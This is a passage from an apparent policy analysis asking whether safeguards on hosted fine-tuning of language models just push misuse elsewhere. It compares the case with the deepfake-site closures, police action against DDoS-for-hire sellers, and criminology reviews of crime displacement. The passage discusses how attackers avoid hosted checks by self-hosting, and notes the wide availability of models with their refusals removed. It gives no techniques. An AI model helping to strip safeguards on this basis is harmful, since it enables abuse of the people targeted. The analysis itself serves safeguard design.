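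The strongest before-and-after study examines the closure of a different site. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including fakes. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after losing a critical service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured weekly activity on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. For each site, they combined activity in other pornography sections into a forecast that had tracked the section for fakes before the events, then compared the forecast with that section's actual activity afterward.

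| Site and section | Weekly change against the forecast | Was the change distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes: posts | +737 | yes |
| Site A, fakes: newly active contributors | +111 | yes |
| Site B, AI-generated: posts | +103 | yes |
| Site B, AI-generated: newly active contributors | +11 | yes |
| Site B, fakes: posts | +17 | no |
| Site B, celebrities: posts | −65 | no |
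| 4chan, requests: posts | +3,294 | weakly |

The 4chan result ranked first among the ten sections compared, the strongest result possible with only ten sections. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86% asked for fake sexual images.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity between sites. Their figures are good evidence that activity on these sites did not collapse, but weaker evidence that it moved, because the study did not follow individual users. Over the 23 weeks, Site A gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than forecast, but MrDeepfakes only ever had 1,880 contributors. Former MrDeepfakes contributors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, even if some people were counted twice because they returned after a two-month gap. The tools for making fakes were also improving quickly during those months, and a forecast based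 on ordinary pornography can't account for that.

The timing raises further doubts. Activity on Site A began to rise in mid-March, before either event, possibly because a British law on online content was coming into force. 4chan was offline for most of the second half of April. Civitai's ban came in the months after the two events, so the study can't separate its effect from theirs. If the ban reduced the supply of fakes, other factors more than offset the reduction on these sites.

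Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite older cases with similar results. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned a forum for such videos in 2018. The same year, two large US sites for sex advertising closed after Congress passed laws against online trafficking, and within months advertisements and visitors had risen significantly on offshore sites. The research on banning communities from social media is more mixed. Some bans reduced activity on the site that imposed them, and others sent people to less visible places.

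### Police action against sellers of denial-of-service attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Some websites sell these attacks, so buyers don't need to know how to carry one out. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), police seized 15 web addresses used by such sellers in December 2018, immediately putting eight services out of action, and announced three arrests.

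*DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) reports that one seller returned using a spare address he had registered six months earlier and left unused. Three days after the seizure, that address was among the million most visited sites in the world. Many other sellers had not lost their addresses. On cybercrime forums, some users said they had moved to another site, some said they had stopped, and others had changed their methods, which researchers took as a sign of minor deterrence.

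A cheaper measure held demand down for longer. British police spent a few thousand pounds on online advertisements warning that buying an attack was a crime, shown to people in the UK who searched for related terms. *Assessing the Aftermath* reports that the number of attacks on UK targets stayed flat for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. This difference makes it more likely that the advertisements were responsible. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term results.

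Under the decision model, a warning might deter buyers more than a seizure does. Seizing one seller's address makes it harder to buy from that seller but not from competitors. A warning that buyers may face prosecution makes buying from any seller riskier, so buyers can't avoid the risk by switching. Hosts of fine-tuning could send a similar warning to customers whose data fails the checks, but it would have to convince them that the law also reaches people who tune a model on their own machines. An attacker might reasonably doubt this, because many harmful uses leave little trace on those machines.

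### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have argued for decades about whether stopping a crime in one place just moves it elsewhere. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier to commit, for instance with better locks or lighting. Each evaluation could look for several kinds of displacement and for the opposite effect, a fall in crimes that the measure did not target. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes research for police forces, gives these results.

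| What offenders might change | Times examined | Signs of displacement | Signs that other crime fell too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

These are shares of the examinations, so the table does not show that a quarter of offenders moved. One evaluation could contribute five or six examinations. Two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was consistent with displacement, and the Center recommends treating the figures as a general guide. Guerette and Bowers also found that when crime did move, on average less moved than was prevented.

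A later review reached a similar conclusion about police operations that concentrate on small areas. In *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) found that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that a fall in crime in the surrounding area was more likely, although they could not test all the evidence statistically.

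The bottom row of the table overstates the case for hosted safeguards because most of its favourable results come from changes of place, and an attacker who leaves a host to tune a model himself is changing his method. Evaluators saw displacement to a new method in 11 of 49 examinations and a wider fall in crime in 6. When changes of place are excluded, displacement appears in 28% of the remaining 300 examinations and a wider fall in 17%. Displacement is still uncommon on these figures, but safeguards on hosted fine-tuning are less likely to reduce misuse elsewhere than patrolling a street is to reduce crime nearby.

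### How fine-tuning compares

Four features help explain why blocking worked better in some of these cases than in others. The judgements in this table are approximate, especially those about how much offenders plan.

| Case | Is there a substitute? | Skill needed to use it | Impulse or plan | Can one person's work serve everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models of real people on Civitai | Yes, archived copies and newer editing tools | Little, and others take requests | Both | Yes, a copied model keeps working |
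| Denial-of-service sellers | Yes, other sellers | Very little | Buyers often on impulse, sellers plan | Only while somebody runs the service |
| Ordinary crime | Often, but less convenient | Usually little | Often on impulse | No |
| Fine-tuning for a general model that doesn't refuse | Yes, stripped models | Little for small models | Probably planned | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the attacker's own material | Only by tuning an open model himself | Considerable | Planned | Rarely |

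In the image and denial-of-service cases, a similar product was available within days, and activity recovered or never fell. Anyone who wants a small language model that doesn't refuse can also find a substitute, since thousands of models with their refusals removed are already available. The finding doesn't apply to a closed vendor's newest model, if the vendor offers it for fine-tuning, because no public archive has a copy.

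On 4chan, people who couldn't make a fake asked others to do it, and a small group of skilled users met many of these requests for free. Cui and colleagues found that one of those users had made 780 of the fakes. Critics can cite this as evidence that attackers' lack of skill protects fewer people than it seems to. The same probably applies to removing a language model's safeguards, which a stranger can do without knowing how the model will be used. It applies less well to training a model on private material, because a fraudster would have to give a stranger his victim's documents or his own plans.

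The crime-prevention results come largely from measures that remove an easy opportunity, and many people who would have taken it don't look for another. Someone who has opened an account with a host, collected training examples and paid for a tuning job has already done some planning. The low displacement rates in ordinary crime are therefore a poor guide to whether he will turn to self-hosting, and it would be a mistake to use 26% as the chance that he does. Those rates may be a better guide to people who only want to see whether a model will say something forbidden, but few of them would bother with fine-tuning.

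One uploaded model can supply everyone and keep working after its maker loses interest, whereas a burglar has to commit each burglary and a denial-of-service seller has to keep his machines running. The Civitai case therefore applies to libraries that remove models stripped of their safeguards. It is weaker evidence about a host that refuses a tuning job, because the refusal stops the model from being made at all.

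Copying also matters less for more specialised models. Volunteers saved adapters of film stars because many people wanted them, but nobody has the same reason to save a model that one fraudster trained to target a single victim.
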